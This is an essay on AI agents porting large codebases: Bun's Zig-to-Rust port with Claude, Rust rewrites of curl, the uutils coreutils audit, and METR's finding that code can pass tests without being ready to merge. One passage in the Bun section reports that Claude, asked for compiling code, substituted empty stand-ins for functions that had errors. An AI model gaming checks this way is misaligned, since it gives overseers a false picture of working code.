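Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes a web server, a package manager and many parsers. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, making it nearly 180 times the size of giflib. Like C, Zig leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, ported it to Rust in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so it has a commercial interest in the port's success.

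Sumner wanted to stop a steady flow of memory bugs, some in code that handles secrets. For example, one function failed to free its copy of a passphrase when an error occurred. The port didn't change the cryptographic algorithms, which Bun takes from BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL.

The work went through several stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust.
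2. Agents worked out how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Rust's compiler often needs to know this, and the Zig code didn't state it.
3. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each file, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth made the corrections.
4. Agents worked through the compiler's errors, including about 16,000 that appeared when they reorganised the code into smaller packages.
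5. They repaired failing tests until the whole suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows.

At peak, about 64 agents worked at once. Sumner watched them for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, some agents ran version-control commands that disrupted the others' work. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude began putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that had errors. A benchmark would penalise such stand-ins only if its tests called them.

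Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version without translation. On one Linux system they made about 1.39 million checks. The port cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices, or 31 cents per line of the original Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

Despite all those checks, the port introduced 19 known regressions, faults that the Zig version didn't have. The team had fixed them all by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently:

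- Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it. Rust's `debug_assert!` disappears from the release build, along with any work that the expression does. One such expression added a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page during development. Updates worked in debug builds and sometimes failed in release builds.
- A Zig helper ignored a leftover byte at the end of text stored in two-byte units. The Rust replacement stopped the whole program. A server that read such text from strangers could have crashed.
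- Claude left a placeholder of 64 for a block size that had been 2,048. Bun could then store only about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and real projects exceeded the new limit. The smaller limit also exposed an indexing mistake that the port had copied from the Zig code. Rust stopped the program at that point, whereas the Zig version on Linux or macOS would have written past the end of the array.

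Two AI reviewers had also checked every file, but they were the same model as the writer, so they may have tended to miss the same differences between the languages. Nineteen faults is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, which is impressively few, but that count includes only the regressions found within about two months.

Sumner says the Rust version of Bun fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, although the team did other work at the same time, such as better detection of memory leaks. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times in a single process, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Bun also became about 2% to 5% faster.

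Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026) supports that claim, having found the unreleased version number 1.4.0 in his copy of the tool. Sumner reports that the tool started faster on Linux but that hardly anyone noticed the change otherwise. Prisma, which launched a public beta of a hosting service on the Rust version, says that it handled the memory leaks and connection failures that occurred with the old one. In July, however, ordinary Bun users could get the Rust version only as a preview.

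The Bun team kept working on security after the port passed its tests. By July the team had completed 11 rounds of review with an Anthropic security tool. A fuzzer had also run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* quotes an expert who calls the result "unidiomatic, Zig-like code" and points to around 13,000 unsafe blocks that someone will have to check. Sumner says about 4% of the code is inside unsafe blocks, and 78% of the blocks are a single line. Some are unavoidable because Bun depends on a JavaScript engine written in C++. The compiler's guarantees depend on people getting all of these blocks right. Sumner deliberately kept the Zig structure so that his team would recognise its own code. That is sensible for a team that has to maintain the program, but the result falls well short of the idiomatic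 Rust that DARPA wants.

### Two Rust versions of curl

Sumner was porting his own project and could retire the old version. An outsider who ports someone else's software has to keep up with the original as it changes. Two such ports of curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, appeared in 2026. Curl's lead developer responded to both that November in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026). The first, urlx, is described by its own project as "a memory-safe, from-scratch reimplementation of curl and libcurl". The second is also called curl, and its developer reports spending $8,600 on it. Stenberg counted 185,000 lines of C in the original and 340,000 lines of Rust in this second port.

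Stenberg isn't surprised that agents could do this in a few weeks. He points out that models have trained on curl's code for years, that curl has extensive documentation and thousands of tests, and that hundreds of open-source programs show how to use it. He thinks writing the code once was never the hard part. While the agents worked on the second port, curl's developers merged more than 300 changes, including over 200 bug fixes and a few vulnerability fixes. The port has none of those fixes, and he expects curl to get another 200 in the following month.

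He also doubts that changing languages would help much. Curl's developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, and he judges that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them. That is 17.3%, far below IFP's figure of 70%.

The rewriters' main argument is memory safety, which Stenberg's own count of 14 vulnerabilities in less than 11 months partly supports. A reader named Jesse, commenting on Stenberg's post, called that count "very good motivation for a Rust rewrite". Jesse added that such counts leave out features that developers never attempt because an unsafe language makes them too risky. Stenberg replied that the curl project has never held back a feature for that reason, and that good architecture, tests and tools make developers confident.

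The price strengthens the rewriters' case. The second port cost less than five cents per line of C. IFP's budget has about 30 cents a line left after paying for expert staff. Translation at curl's price would fit easily within that, while translation at Bun's price would use all of it.

Stenberg's figure of 67 assumes that a Rust version would have the same logic errors as the C version, which is reasonable for a faithful port. A version written from scratch could avoid some of those errors but would probably add new ones, as Bun's port did. Nobody can tell whether a rewrite would avoid more errors than it adds until one has had the same scrutiny as curl.

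The maintenance objection is harder to answer. Stenberg accepts that the rewriters could convert curl's changes, about 11 a day, into Rust as they appear. Agents could plausibly do much of that work. But the Rust version would still depend on curl's developers to find bugs, judge users' requests and decide what to change. It would protect its users from some memory faults, but it would not replace the curl project.

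### Security faults in a rewrite by people

A fair assessment of AI ports compares them with rewrites by people, which also have serious faults. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, adopted the uutils project's Rust replacements for its basic file and text commands in version 25.10. In *44 CVEs in uutils*, Endler describes the replacements as "written by people who knew what they were doing".

Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* says that Ubuntu hired the security firm Zellic to audit the commands after Ubuntu's own review raised serious concerns. Zellic found 113 issues in two rounds between December 2025 and March 2026, 73 of them in the first. Coopersmith (2026), in *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, quotes Zellic's summary of the first round, which rates seven issues as critical. The uutils developers had resolved the vast majority of the 113 issues by the time Ubuntu published its update.

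Funk (2026) reports in *uutils coreutils CVEs* that 44 bugs received CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to Endler, Rust's compiler checks, its standard linter and its tool for finding known-vulnerable packages caught none of them. This doesn't rule out memory faults among the 44, because Rust's checks can miss them in unsafe code. Arthur notes in *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary* that code review uncovered most of the bugs.

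Races between programs were an important group of flaws. Suppose an administrator runs `rm`, the delete command, on a user's folder. The command checks that the name refers to a real folder, then uses the name again to open the folder and delete its contents. If the user replaces the folder with a link between these steps, `rm` may delete the contents of a system folder instead. A safer program opens the folder once and keeps using that open folder, so changing what the name refers to has no effect. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Uucore package* (2026) lists one finding where uutils had this protection but enabled it only on Linux, leaving macOS and FreeBSD exposed.

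A test that runs the old and new `rm` on the same folders would pass, because nobody swaps a folder during the test. Because of this risk, Ubuntu kept the older GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in its April 2026 release, 26.04, and planned to switch to the Rust versions in 26.10.

The audit didn't find every problem either. In the discussion under Ubuntu's update, a user reported that using the new `install` command to put a program in `/sbin`, a standard location for system programs, could replace the `/sbin` link itself.

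Zellic's 113 findings in uutils and Bun's 19 regressions don't show whether people or AI write safer Rust. Zellic's auditors spent months looking for security faults, while Bun's list covers every kind of known regression, including a stray letter on the screen. The audit does show that experienced programmers using a memory-safe language can still leave dozens of vulnerabilities in a rewrite, so evaluators shouldn't assume a rewrite is safe because people wrote it.

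### METR's study of code that passed its tests

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) measured how often code that passes tests is ready to use. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now long outdated, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the maintainers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

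METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of these also had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar errors, and one still had a mistake in its main function. The researchers estimated that submissions that passed would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

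Those estimates are rough. The original developers didn't make them, the sample was tiny and the agent software was basic. Both projects also have stricter standards than most. The study is more useful as an early demonstration of the gap between passing tests and usable code than as a measure of today's agents. Less than a year later, Sumner merged a port of more than half a million lines.

Some of METR's complaints matter less for a port, which can reuse the original's tests, as Bun's port did, and much of its documentation. Other problems, such as code that is hard to read or likely to break when someone changes it, matter just as much in a port.

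### What porting scores measure and what they leave out

Porting scores measure an agent's precision, persistence and ability to follow a specification, including the parts that seem odd or pointless. Those abilities account for much of what Claude's agents contributed to Bun.

Ports and reimplementations provide much less evidence of an AI's ability to choose a design. In a port, most of the design comes from the original program. Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, and Google's engineers decided which parts of giflib's interface to preserve. Even in a black-box reimplementation, where the agent does design the program, the score doesn't depend on how clear the design is.

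The score also doesn't account for review. By July, Bun had about 780,000 lines of Rust. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 3,900 hours, or nearly two working years, to read them all. Sumner estimates that the port saved three years of labour, so a full reading would use up much of that saving. IFP expects review to be the bottleneck. Sumner read a good deal of the code himself and otherwise checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, so anyone who depends on the port still has to decide how much unread code to trust.

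Benchmark grading ends before maintenance begins, so an agent loses no points for code that will be hard to change. It also never has to answer a bug report or decide whether a new feature is worth the effort.
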